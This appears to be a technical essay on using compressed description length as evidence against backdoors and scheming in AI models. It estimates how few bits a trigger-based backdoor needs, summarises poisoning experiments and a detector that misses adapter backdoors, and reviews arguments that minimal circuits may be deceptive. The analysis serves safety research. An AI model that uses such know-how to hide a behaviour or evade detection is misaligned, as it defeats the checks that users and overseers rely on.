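# Compressed description length as evidence against hidden behaviors in AI models

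## What is claimed when a model is shown to compress

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones. A large model has billions of weights, and nobody chooses them by hand.

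Many trained networks can be compressed a great deal. Engineers do this to save memory and computing time, and some researchers do it to find out what a model computes. The compressed version might be a page of code or a network with far fewer weights, and its outputs match the original's exactly or nearly.

Compressing a model can provide evidence against hidden behaviors, which are things the model does only under conditions that ordinary testing does not meet. Testers cannot try every input, but if a short description covers everything the model does, and the intended behavior takes up most of that description, little room is left for a hidden rule. How strong this evidence is depends on what was compressed and how accurately the description reproduces it.

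### Backdoors and latent conditional policies

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that somebody planted, and its trigger is the input feature that switches it on. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier for US street signs that identifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it carries a special sticker, which is the trigger. A customer who tests such a classifier on ordinary photographs finds good accuracy and no sign of the backdoor.

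A latent conditional policy is a rule of the form "if this condition holds, act differently" that arose in ordinary training, without anyone planting it as an attacker would plant a backdoor. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on the theory of keeping AI systems to their intended goals. Its paper *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes a system that performs well on its training objective unless there are clues that it has left its training environment. An office assistant with such a policy would follow instructions when its inputs looked like training exercises and disregard them when the inputs looked like real work.

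Unplanted rules can be much cruder than that. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes "natural backdoors", which come from low-level features in normal training data. Despite their name, they count as latent conditional policies because nobody planted them.

### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

The description length of a model is the number of bits needed to write it down in a stated code. The crudest code lists the weights, so a billion weights at 16 bits each take 16 billion bits. Other codes store the training process. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) explains prequential coding, in which the sender transmits the training data in compressed form and the receiver repeats the training run to arrive at the same network. Any code from which a receiver can rebuild the model gives an upper bound on the length of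 the shortest possible description.

The minimum description length principle, a related idea, concerns the compression of data. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Ollivier and Blier, 2018) describes a good model of some data as one that compresses the data losslessly, even when the length of the model's own description is counted. A short total length shows that the model has found regularities in the data, but not whether the model itself has hidden behaviors.

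The length of an object's shortest possible description is usually defined as its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs the object. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a one-line program prints it. For a record of a million coin flips, the shortest program is almost certainly close to a million bits long.

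The number depends on the language, though only up to a constant. Suppose someone has the shortest program for an object $s$ in language B. To run it on a machine that understands only language A, they put in front of it an interpreter for B, written in A. If the interpreter is $c$ bits long, then

$$K_A(s) \le K_B(s) + c,$$

and $c$ is the same for every object $s$. The same reasoning works in the other direction, so the two languages never differ by more than a fixed amount.

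It is less clear whether one may ignore the constant. Carlsmith, in a report on "scheming" (AI systems that fake good behavior in training in order to gain power), uses the term "re-writing simplicity" for the length of the code that restates what a network does. Carlsmith notes that discussions often dismiss the constant, and doubts that anyone has shown when this is safe. This doubt is serious here because an interpreter may run to thousands of bits, while a hidden rule may take only a few dozen. One could design a language with a single-symbol command for "treat a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit", which would add almost nothing to the description length of the backdoored model. Anyone arguing from small amounts of leftover space therefore has to fix the language in advance and keep to it.

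Kolmogorov complexity is also impossible to compute in general. A search through all programs, shortest first, would run into some that never halt, and no method identifies all of these in advance. An upper bound is easy to get by adding the size of the compressed object to the size of the decompressor. Lower bounds are harder, because a theorem of Gregory Chaitin states that, for any fixed set of axioms, there is a length beyond which nobody can prove from those axioms that any particular object needs that many bits.

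### The claim in its strongest form

Suppose that a code of $L$ bits reproduces everything a model does, on every input, and that no code in the same language can express the intended behavior in fewer than $B$ bits. Then at most $L - B$ bits, called the room, are left to encode anything else. If a hidden rule would add $h$ bits to any description of the intended behavior, and $h$ is larger than $L - B$, the model does not contain that rule. For example, if $L$ is 1,000 bits and $B$ is 950, the room is at most 50 bits, so the model cannot contain a rule that adds 200.

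A related argument appeared earlier in research on image classifiers. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reasoned in *Fine-Pruning* that a backdoor attack can succeed only if the network has spare learning capacity, because the network must misbehave on triggered inputs and still do its normal job on all the others. By this reasoning, a network with no spare capacity has no room for a backdoor.

$L$ is the easiest of the three quantities to establish, because any working code is enough. $h$ may be very small, because a hidden rule can reuse machinery that the intended behavior already needs. $B$ is a lower bound, and Chaitin's theorem shows that such bounds cannot be proved for long descriptions in a general programming language. In practice, a researcher can estimate $B$ only from the shortest known code for the intended behavior. If a shorter code exists, the estimate is too high, and the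 room for a hidden rule looks smaller than it is.

### Short programs, looped blocks and distilled students

The argument also requires that the code reproduce the model on *every* input. Lossless compression meets this requirement because it restores the exact model. Lossy compression produces a copy that is known to match the model only approximately, and only on the inputs that were checked.

A program extracted from a model can reproduce the model exactly or only approximate it. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) produce both kinds from small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They first translate the transformer into a dialect of RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's own. This translation is exact if layer normalization, a rescaling step inside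 the network, acts as a linear operation. But the program is enormous, and its size grows exponentially with the number of layers. To shorten it, they remove the parts that make no appreciable difference to the output and replace learned components with ready-made ones where they can. They accept the shorter program as an approximation if it gives the same predictions as the transformer on a large enough share of inputs.

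Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, start from small recurrent networks, which read an input one item at a time and update an internal state as they go. Their method groups the internal states into clusters, writes the network's update rules as lookup tables over those clusters, and searches for the simplest formulas that fit the tables. The output is a Python program. They aim for the program's behavior to be equivalent to the network's, which they define by accuracy on a given dataset. If the network makes no mistakes on that dataset, the program should make none either. Outside the dataset, the equivalence is a guess, though perhaps a good one.

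A looped block is a group of layers that runs several times in a row with the same weights, so it can replace a longer stack of layers with separate weights. Rewriting a model this way would be lossless if the original layers already repeated one another exactly. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) rewrite vision models as loops but require only a small average error over natural images, so the copy is lossy.

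Distillation trains a second network, the student, to imitate the first, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, and it is a lossy copy. This is easy to confuse with lossless compression of the teacher, because a researcher may then compress the student losslessly, as Qiu and colleagues do. They state explicitly that their code is lossless for the student and not for the teacher. A short code for the student therefore doesn't show that the teacher can be losslessly compressed to the same size.

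A student model's fidelity is how often, and on which inputs, it gives the same output as its teacher. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) separates fidelity from generalization, which is how well the student does the task on new data. A student can generalize well with low fidelity, and one that outperforms its teacher must differ from it on some inputs.

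### A classifier with one exceptional input

A toy example shows what a compressed description can leave out. Suppose a classifier takes a string of 20 bits, so there are $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. It outputs the first bit of the string on every input except one, $x^*$, where it outputs the opposite. ARC's formal model of a backdoor has the same structure, with an original function and a modified one that behave alike on almost all inputs and differ at the trigger.

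The classifier takes 1,048,576 bits to write out as a table, one for each input. A lossless code can replace the table with a short program that returns the first bit, except on $x^*$, where it returns the opposite. The program has to contain $x^*$, so anyone who reads it will find the exception. Storing $x^*$ takes about 20 bits if the string has no pattern, and fewer if it is something like twenty ones in a row.

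A lossy code can keep only "return the first bit". This copy is shorter and matches the original on all but one of a million inputs. A test that compares the two on 10,000 different strings, picked at random, has slightly less than a 1 percent chance of including $x^*$, the input where they differ. If the test misses $x^*$, the two agree on every string tested, and the test doesn't show that the copy has lost an exception the original still has.

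The program with the exception and the program without it are both thousands of times shorter than the table, so a high compression ratio does not by itself rule out an exception. Ruling one out would require knowing both the length of the lossless program and the minimum length of the clean rule to within about 20 bits.

The lossy copy becomes a lossless code again if we append a list of the inputs on which it errs. In the toy case the list has a single entry. Suppose instead that a copy agrees with its original on 99 percent of the million strings. The list then has about 10,500 entries, and if they follow no pattern, writing it takes about 85,000 bits with any code. The length of the copy does not include those bits. Compiling the list also requires knowing where the two disagree, which is feasible for a million inputs but infeasible for a language model.

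### The copy as a witness and as a replacement

People use a compressed copy of a model in two ways. They can keep using the original and treat the copy as evidence about what the original contains, or they can use the copy in place of the original.

A losslessly compressed copy of a model is excellent evidence about the original. It is the same model in another notation, so its length directly limits how much room the original has for hidden behaviors. Replacing the original with the copy improves nothing, because the copy preserves any backdoor the original has.

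A lossy copy of a model is unreliable evidence about the original. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, showed why for simple models that researchers build to explain complicated ones. A completely faithful explanation would equal the original, which nobody would then need, and anything less faithful can be wrong about the original on some inputs. Rudin adds that even when the outputs match almost perfectly, the two models may reach them differently. A simple model might reproduce predictions of who will be arrested again by using race, when the original used age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, argues that researchers who find no "deception circuits" in a simplified stand-in cannot conclude that the target model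 has none.

A high rate of agreement is limited evidence that a simplified model is faithful to the original, because some of the agreement simply reflects that both models can do the task. Stanton and colleagues point out that two independently trained models, one correct on 75 percent of inputs and the other on 95 percent, must agree on at least 70 percent of them. The result also depends on which inputs are tested. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) warns that a simplified model may look faithful on familiar kinds of input but fail to capture the original's behavior on others. Triggers are usually unfamiliar inputs, since an attacker picks them so that ordinary data will not set off the hidden behavior.

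Most of these objections matter much less if the compressed copy replaces the original model. If the copy ignores the sticker on the stop sign, its disagreement with the original is an improvement. Only the copy's room for hidden behavior now matters, and the copy's description length limits that room whether or not the copy is faithful to the original. Someone still has to check whether the hidden rule survived the copying, whether the copying introduced a new one, and whether the copy still does its job, including in rare cases. Lossy compression does not distinguish between a planted exception and one that the designers wanted. If $x^*$ in the toy classifier stood for an emergency in which the opposite answer is correct, a copy that dropped the exception would be dangerous because it would get that emergency wrong.

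## How many bits a hidden behavior needs

As a formula, the room in a description is

$$R = L - B,$$

where $L$ is the length of the description found and $B$ is the least length that the intended behavior requires. A hidden rule that adds $h$ bits fits only if $h$ is no larger than $R$.

Overestimating $B$ is dangerous because it can make a real backdoor look impossible, and $B$ is also harder to establish than $L$. If $L$ is too high, the result is only overcautious, because the formula shows more room than the model has.

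### Why nobody can prove a large lower bound

Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. By Chaitin's theorem, there is a threshold above which no lower bound on $K(x)$ can be proved, whatever $x$ is. *The Surprise Examination Paradox and the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2010) notes that the threshold depends on the programming language and on the mathematical theory used for the proof.

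The proof builds on Berry's paradox, which concerns the phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under eleven words". The phrase has ten words, so it defines the number in under eleven words, which contradicts its description of the number.

Chaitin's version counts bits instead of words. Suppose the theory contains a proof of $K(y) > n$ for some string $y$ and some large $n$. A program can go through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes $K(y) > n$ for any $y$, and print that $y$. The program contains the rules of the theory and the search procedure, which take a fixed number of bits $c$, and the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. If $n$ is larger than $c + \log_2 n$, the program is shorter than $n$ bits but prints a string that was proved to need more than $n$. With $c$ = 5,000 and $n$ = 6,000, for example, the program is about 5,013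 bits long. The proved statement is therefore false, so a sound theory cannot contain such a proof.

The threshold is low compared with the size of neural networks. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses 5,000 bits as an illustrative figure for ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. Almost all 6,000-bit strings need more than 5,000 bits to describe, but if that figure is right, this cannot be proved in ZFC for any of them. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives a ceiling of roughly 100,000 bits for most natural choices of theory and language.

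The theorem is about strings, but it also applies to behavior, because a model's outputs on a finite, easily listed set of inputs form a string. Any program for the behavior can print this string if a short loop is added to run it on each input, and any program that prints the string can serve as a lookup table for the behavior. The shortest programs of the two kinds therefore differ in length only by a small overhead, so a proof that one is long would prove that the other is too.

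A student model with a billion weights at 4 bits each has 4 billion bits. Even if the threshold is 100,000 bits, the largest $B$ anyone could prove is about 100,000, so the provable room is still about 3,999,900,000 bits, nearly the whole model.

A lower bound can still be very likely without being provable. For example, fewer than one in $2^{100}$ records of a million coin flips can be produced by a program more than 100 bits shorter than the record. But this argument doesn't apply to the behaviors designers want from language models, such as following instructions and writing code, because those behaviors weren't generated at random.

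That leaves estimates based on the shortest known code, which can be far too high. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) discusses finetuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. One known method stores the resulting change at about one bit per weight, or 3 billion bits for a model with 3 billion weights. But the largest finetuning dataset in the study takes only 30 million bits, and a receiver who has the original model can repeat the training with that dataset. Treating the first figure as the minimum would therefore overestimate it by a factor of 100.

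### A budget for one backdoor

The size of $h$ is easier to estimate. Consider a backdoor whose trigger is a sequence of five tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so the whole trigger takes

$$5 \times \log_2 128{,}000 \approx 85 \text{ bits}.$$

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about $3.4 \times 10^{25}$ five-token triggers. A tester who tried a billion every second would need about a billion years to try them all. A sixth token would multiply the tester's work by 128,000 but add only 17 bits to the description. A behavior can therefore be impractical to find by testing and still add very little to the description's length.

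The backdoor also has to specify what the model does when the trigger appears. If the model already represents the behavior, a pointer to it is enough. Carlsmith estimated the size of such a pointer while discussing whether simplicity favors deceptive goals. If a model has $2^{50}$ concepts (roughly $10^{15}$) that could serve as goals, each can have its own 50-bit label, so a pointer needs at most 50 bits on average.

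The estimate assumes that the model's encoding is about as efficient as these labels, and that the goal has a label of about average length. It also treats the model as a database of concepts with a slot for a goal, a toy picture that Carlsmith doubts we should rely on. Applying the estimate to behaviors as well as goals is a further stretch. The result doesn't depend much on the number of concepts, though. If the model had $2^{100}$ concepts, a million billion times as many, the pointer would grow to only 100 bits.

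Finally, something has to connect the trigger to the behavior. In a formal language, this connection can be very short. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2026) defines a small programming language and shows how to turn its programs into neural networks. In that language, one statement compares a variable with a constant, and another chooses between two values based on the result. A trained network has no ready-made statements like these, so a larger allowance seems fair. I assume 1,000 bits for the connection, which is a guess and not a measurement.

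The total is 85 + 50 + 1,000 = 1,135 bits. The student with a billion 4-bit weights is about 3.5 million times as large. Ruling out the backdoor by counting bits would require knowing $B$ to within about three parts in ten million. If the allowance for wiring is too low by a factor of a thousand, the backdoor takes about a million bits, which is still only 1/4,000 of the student. Compressing the student by another factor of a thousand wouldn't help much either, since 4 million bits could still hold the 1,135-bit rule about 3,500 times over.

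### The cost depends on what the model already knows

The pointer can be short only because the model already contains whatever it points to. Carlsmith also gives a rough upper limit for storing a concept from scratch. If a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1 percent of them to store concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most a million weights on average. The description of a rule that uses the concept of honesty would have to include those weights in an empty network, but needs only the pointer in a model that already has the concept.

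The same holds for the condition. A latent conditional policy might depend on whether an input looks like a training exercise. If the model already makes this distinction for other reasons, the policy can use a second pointer of about 50 bits instead of encoding a trigger phrase.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues give this idea a formal definition. The complexity of a task $T$ at score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is

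$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

In words, it is the length of the shortest program $P$ that scores at least $\delta$ given access to the model's weights. This minimum cannot be computed, so they built working programs and measured their lengths. Some contain a compressed prompt, others compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. The programs are in Python, and the standard machine learning libraries do not count toward their length.

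Some of the programs were very short. Before adaptation, the models in the study solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, to 72.2 percent. A 3,992-bit program raised the English-to-French translation score of the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

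The length of the program needed depended heavily on the starting model. After pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on the math problems. After post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to its score. Post-training had included the training problems from the same collection, which may partly explain the drop. Either way, the weights now held information that an outside program previously had to supply.

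Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) describe an even smaller update in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They trained a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, and adjusted only 13 numbers, which take 208 bits at 16 bits each. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76 to 91 percent. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised it only to 83 percent. Larger models needed smaller updates to come within 5 percent of their best performance. They note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, which would make the skill unusually easy to bring out.

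These updates show that a few hundred or a few thousand bits can cause a large change in behavior when the model already has most of what the new behavior requires. They don't directly measure how many bits a backdoor needs, because they add useful skills and have no triggers. If larger models also need smaller updates for harmful behavior, $h$ falls as models grow.

### What planted backdoors cost in practice

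Many backdoor experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which finetunes a model by freezing its original weights and training a pair of small matrices alongside each large one. People share these small matrices as files called adapters, and the "rank" sets their size. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) used adapters to train a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to recognize malicious prompts. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones produced a backdoor that made the classifier let through every malicious prompt containing the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary test prompts was 95.7 percent, the same as without the poisoned examples.

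Smaller adapters weakened the attack. With 25 poisoned examples, the average attack success rate was 100 percent at ranks 16 and 32 but 52.8 percent at rank 8, while ordinary accuracy stayed between 95.4 and 96.6 percent. Slower learning by the smaller adapter is a more likely explanation than a lack of capacity. Even a rank-8 adapter has millions of weights, thousands of times more than the budget of 1,135 bits requires, and the larger adapters were also unreliable when they had fewer poisoned examples. At rank 16, the success rate rose from 31 percent with 15 examples to 94 percent with 24.

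The learned trigger was also simpler than the planted one. Lelle had used a citation of one internet standard, but the backdoor responded to 96 percent of prompts that cited any standard in the same series. Citations of other standards with the same layout triggered it only 17 percent of the time. The model had apparently learned to respond to the one rare token that names the series. A single token takes about 17 bits to specify, so the 85 bits in the budget may be too many. With a different trigger, made of common words, the model did learn a combination of several tokens.

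Backdoors planted in pretraining need more examples but still take few bits relative to the size of the model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. It worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

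The number of poisoned documents sets an upper bound on the backdoor's description length. To reproduce the backdoor, a receiver who already has the clean data and the training code needs only those documents and their places in the training order. The documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or roughly 7 million bits at 17 bits per token. The true length is probably far lower, because most of those tokens are random gibberish that the model does not have to store. Even 7 million bits is only 0.014 percent of the size of a 13-billion-weight model stored at 4 bits per weight.

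The number of documents stayed the same, so this ceiling does not rise as models get larger and their descriptions get longer. Compressing a model to a tenth of its size is therefore weaker evidence against a backdoor in a large model than in a small one.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in finetuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. But their backdoors were simple, and more complicated behavior might need more poisoned documents. They also did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switches the output from English to German.

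### Finding a backdoor in a summary of the weights

A backdoor with a short description can still change the weights a lot, because training does not store it in its shortest form. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tested whether a language model can detect such changes. Bulut finetuned Gemma 3 270M, a small open model, 1,520 times to write code for web requests. Some versions had a backdoor that sent requests to a different web address when a trigger phrase appeared.

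A fixed script compared each finetuned model's weights with those of the base model and condensed the difference into one page. The page has 80 rows listing the tokens that the finetuning affected most and how often the same effect appeared in clean finetunes. GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, then read the page, six example tasks and a short brief stating what the finetuning was meant to change. It had to decide whether the finetuned model did anything else that mattered for security. Neither the script nor GPT-6 Astra ran any text through the finetuned model.

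The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2 percent. When Bulut deleted the rows that revealed the backdoor, the reviewer flagged none of the 47, and when he deleted the same number of other rows, it flagged 41. In one example, the backdoor's rule could be written in a line of code, but the word it inserts into addresses stood out in 20 separate directions of weight change, spread over seven layers.

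The results were worse for other backdoors. The reviewer caught 6 of 15 that added an extra web request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. It also missed all 48 backdoored LoRA adapters, which do not change the part of the network that the page describes in the most detail. When the same reviewer read a comparison of the two models' outputs on the example tasks, it caught 41 of those 48 and 46 of the original 47. These outputs came from running the models without the trigger, so the backdoors had also slightly changed the models' behavior on ordinary inputs.

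The page seems to matter more than the reader. A simple script that looked for unexpected words in the same rows also flagged 40 of the 47, though it raised false alarms on 26 clean models instead of 7. Bulut did not test an attacker who knows about the page and tries to keep the backdoor off it. The page is also a very lossy summary of the change, so a page with nothing suspicious is weak evidence that the model is clean.

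### Measuring from a trusted base model

Bulut's reviewer looked only at what finetuning had changed, and the counting argument can do the same. Write $\theta_0$ for the weights of a base model that one trusts, $\theta_1$ for the finetuned weights and $T$ for the task that the finetuning was meant to teach. The room in the update is

$$R_{\text{update}} = L(\theta_1 \mid \theta_0) - B(T \mid \theta_0),$$

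where both lengths are for a receiver who already has the base model. The billions of bits that the two models share drop out.

This can make the test much tighter. The table compares several descriptions with the estimated 1,135-bit backdoor.

| Description | Bits | Multiples of 1,135 bits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complete student, one billion 4-bit weights | 4,000,000,000 | 3.5 million |
| Larger adaptation program from Vergara-Browne and colleagues | 1,200,000 | 1,060 |
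| Their 4,358-bit program for math problems | 4,358 | 3.8 |
| 13-number update from Morris and colleagues | 208 | 0.18 |

In the last row, the whole update is shorter than the backdoor. The test then doesn't depend on $B$, because $B$ cannot be negative and so the room is at most $L$. A description of a few hundred bits relative to the base would rule out every hidden rule that needs more bits than that. Chaitin's theorem doesn't prevent this test, because it requires no proof about the shortest way to do the task.

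Even so, the 208 bits do not prove that the update is clean. Most of the 1,135 bits come from the guess about wiring, and the trigger and the pointer together take only 135 bits, which would fit in 208. The 208 bits also exclude the code that applies the update. Each of the 13 numbers scales a fixed random matrix, and a supplier who chose those matrices could hide information in them. The user would have to generate the matrices independently or count their bits as well.

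Ordinary adapters are much larger than this. An adapter with millions of weights at 16 bits each takes tens of millions of bits, so it would need much more compression before the bit count could rule out any hidden behavior. If the compression is lossy, the count applies to the compressed update, not to the one the supplier delivered.

The main condition is that the base model can be trusted. A backdoor like those of Souly and colleagues, planted during pretraining, is already in $\theta_0$ and adds nothing to the length of the update. If the base contains an inactive harmful rule, an update might activate it using only the bits needed to point to it. Relative description length is therefore a tighter test than total length, but only of what the finetuning added. It suits a company that has examined one base model carefully and receives many small updates to it. For a model from an unknown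 source, an evaluator would have to use the total length instead.

### When the input supplies the rule

A model can also act on a hidden rule that is not in its description. This happens when the model works as an interpreter, a program that reads and runs other programs. An interpreter can be short, and its description contains none of the programs that people later run on it.

Transformers can work this way. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it executes programs supplied in its input. The input contains a list of commands, a memory and a scratchpad for intermediate results. In each pass, the transformer copies the data for the current command from memory to the scratchpad, carries out the command and writes the result back. The output then becomes the input to the next pass.

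One version runs a language with a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different line if the result is zero or less. Repeated often enough, this instruction can perform any computation. The transformer needs nine layers to run this language, and none of the constructions needs more than thirteen. The number of layers depends on the work in one instruction, not the program's length, so the same weights can run a program of ten lines or ten thousand if the input has enough space.

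*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) later proved that a single transformer, with a fixed number of bits for its weights, can compute any computable function if the prompt describes the right program. The context window, which is the space for text, has to grow with the memory the computation needs. *Position* (2026), a paper on the role of context management in such results, points out that this universality requires inputs of unlimited length. Real models have a finite window and can run only what fits in it. A rule of 1,135 bits would fit easily, since it takes at most about 67 tokens at 17 bits each.

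These results show what a transformer could do with suitable weights, but not whether training would produce those weights. Giannou and colleagues caution that their constructions have nothing in common with how real language models are trained. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024), which also constructs a transformer that can run any program from its prompt, notes that a model would not necessarily learn to be such a transformer just because one exists. But current assistants do follow written instructions, including conditional ones. An assistant that reads "if the customer mentions a refund, reply in French" will usually reply in French when a refund comes up, although nobody put that rule into its weights.

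The counting argument is still correct in this case, but it doesn't rule out harmful behavior specified in the input. If the intended behavior is to follow whatever instructions arrive, $B$ already includes the bits needed for an interpreter. A model with no room beyond $B$ can still carry out a harmful rule from its input, because the input supplies the rule's bits and following it is part of the behavior that $B$ describes.

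Some of that text can be inspected in advance, such as the fixed instructions that the operators of many assistants place before every conversation. These instructions are part of the deployed system's description, and a thousand tokens of them add at most 17,000 bits to $L$, enough for about fifteen rules of the estimated size. Web pages, emails and files reach the assistant only once it is in use, so a description length measured beforehand can't include them.

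## Whether the shortest program could itself contain a hidden policy

Perfect compression would leave the shortest program that does well in training. That program could not contain a rule that can be deleted without hurting its performance in training, because deleting the rule would leave a shorter program that does equally well. This excludes a backdoor written as a separate "if" statement that never affects a training example. But the same piece of code may make a program behave well in training and badly elsewhere, and removing that code would hurt its performance in training.

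### Christiano's question about minimal circuits

Paul Christiano's *Open question* (2018) asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a "daemon". A circuit here is a set of logic gates wired without loops, and the smallest circuit is the one with the fewest gates. Christiano calls a program a daemon if it has its own goal and predicts well only because doing so serves that goal. It may stop predicting well under different conditions, so a daemon is a latent conditional policy that comes from scheming.

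Christiano suspects that the shortest program could not contain a hidden policy, which he calls a daemon. A daemon has to work out whether to predict well, and during training it always decides that it should. Replacing that calculation with a fixed "yes" gives a smaller circuit that solves the problem equally well and can never decide otherwise, so the circuit with the daemon was not the smallest.

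The circuit with the fewest gates may not have the shortest description. A program can use a short loop to repeat a thousand-gate step a million times, but a circuit without loops needs a billion gates to do the same work. The number of gates therefore measures the amount of computation, and Christiano's optimism applies only to selection for computational efficiency. Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction, favors short programs no matter how long they run, and Christiano is "pretty convinced" that daemons are a real problem in that case.

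Even for circuits, the intuition is hard to turn into a proof. The natural approach is to find a procedure that turns any circuit with a daemon into a smaller one without it. But cryptographic obfuscation could mix the daemon's calculations with the useful ones so thoroughly that no efficient procedure could separate them. A smaller circuit might still exist, but nobody would have a practical way to find it, or to tell that the circuit they had was not the smallest.

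The intuition also covers only some daemons. In the comments on *Open question*, Wei Dai gave the example of human evolution. People evolved goals such as eating tasty food and making friends, which used to lead to descendants, instead of a single goal of leaving many descendants, which would have required them to calculate how to reach it. A minimal circuit might use the same kind of shortcut to save computation, and would then keep pursuing its subgoals where they no longer helped. Christiano agreed, and limited the argument to daemons that perform well as a means to something else. A circuit that follows a shortcut has no scheming calculation to cut out, because the shortcut is how it solves the problem.

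Another commenter proposed a circuit trained to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. During training, the opponent imitates a different, weaker player. The smallest circuit that predicts the training games contains a copy of that player, so its predictions fail when the opponent later stops imitating it. Answering a different comment, Christiano expected that a theorem would have to exclude problems with goal-directed behavior built into them. That exclusion would seriously limit the theorem's use for language models, which learn from text by people who have goals and sometimes deceive each other.

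### Hubinger's construction

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that some minimal circuits are deceptive, meaning they perform well in training but fail harmfully elsewhere. The argument assumes that, for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that does well on average works by searching for a good policy and then running it. It also assumes that the policy the circuit finds is deceptive on at least one of those tasks.

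The construction then merges the tasks $T_1, \dots, T_n$ into one large task $T^*$. Each episode of $T^*$ starts in one of the old tasks and never leaves it, and the rewards stay the same. If all the tasks are equally likely, a policy $\pi$ has the expected score

$$V_{T^*}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_{T_i}(\pi).$$

A circuit's score on $T^*$ equals its average score on the separate tasks, so the smallest circuit that reaches a given score is the same in both cases. That circuit is deceptive whenever an episode starts in the bad task, so $T^*$ is a single task whose minimal circuit is deceptive.

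The merging step is sound but contributes little to the conclusion. A commenter noted that the proof uses neither the assumption about search nor any property of deception, so any other property could replace deception. The proof shows only that a bad minimal circuit for a set of tasks is also a bad minimal circuit for one combined task. Hubinger agreed that the proof is very general, but answered that search makes the premises plausible.

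Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the smallest circuit would search. He argued that people use machine learning when they cannot write down a solution directly, but a minimal circuit could contain the best policy for each task and a few tests to tell the tasks apart. Hubinger answered that stored solutions take more space with every added task, whereas a learning algorithm does not grow. Repeatedly stepping downhill, for instance, is hard to improve on as a way to find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve. Shah accepted that search beats a table of answers when the possible inputs are unlimited, but still expected a set of good direct methods to beat search. The premise that the smallest circuit would search seems more plausible for a general assistant than for a street-sign classifier, because an assistant has to handle tasks that nobody listed in advance.

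The premise that search will find a deceptive policy on some task is harder to assess. Hubinger supports it by arguing that a fast search does not necessarily find fast policies. Real-world data mostly follow simple patterns, so an efficient search has to favor simple policies, and the simplest policy may be deceptive even if the fastest is not. The construction therefore depends on the separate claim that short programs tend to scheme.

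In 2021 Christiano called Hubinger's argument a "reasonably convincing negative answer" to the original question. But in the construction, the deception comes from a search inside the circuit, and nothing makes that inner search look for small circuits too. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee". Christiano suggested that evaluators who understand why one kind of search is safer could reward a model for using it internally, but he was unsure whether this would work.

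### Why the shortest program might scheme

Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) sets out the claim about short programs. It treats a capable model as having three parts, so that its length is roughly

$$L(\text{model}) \approx L(\text{world knowledge}) + L(\text{search procedure}) + L(\text{goal}).$$

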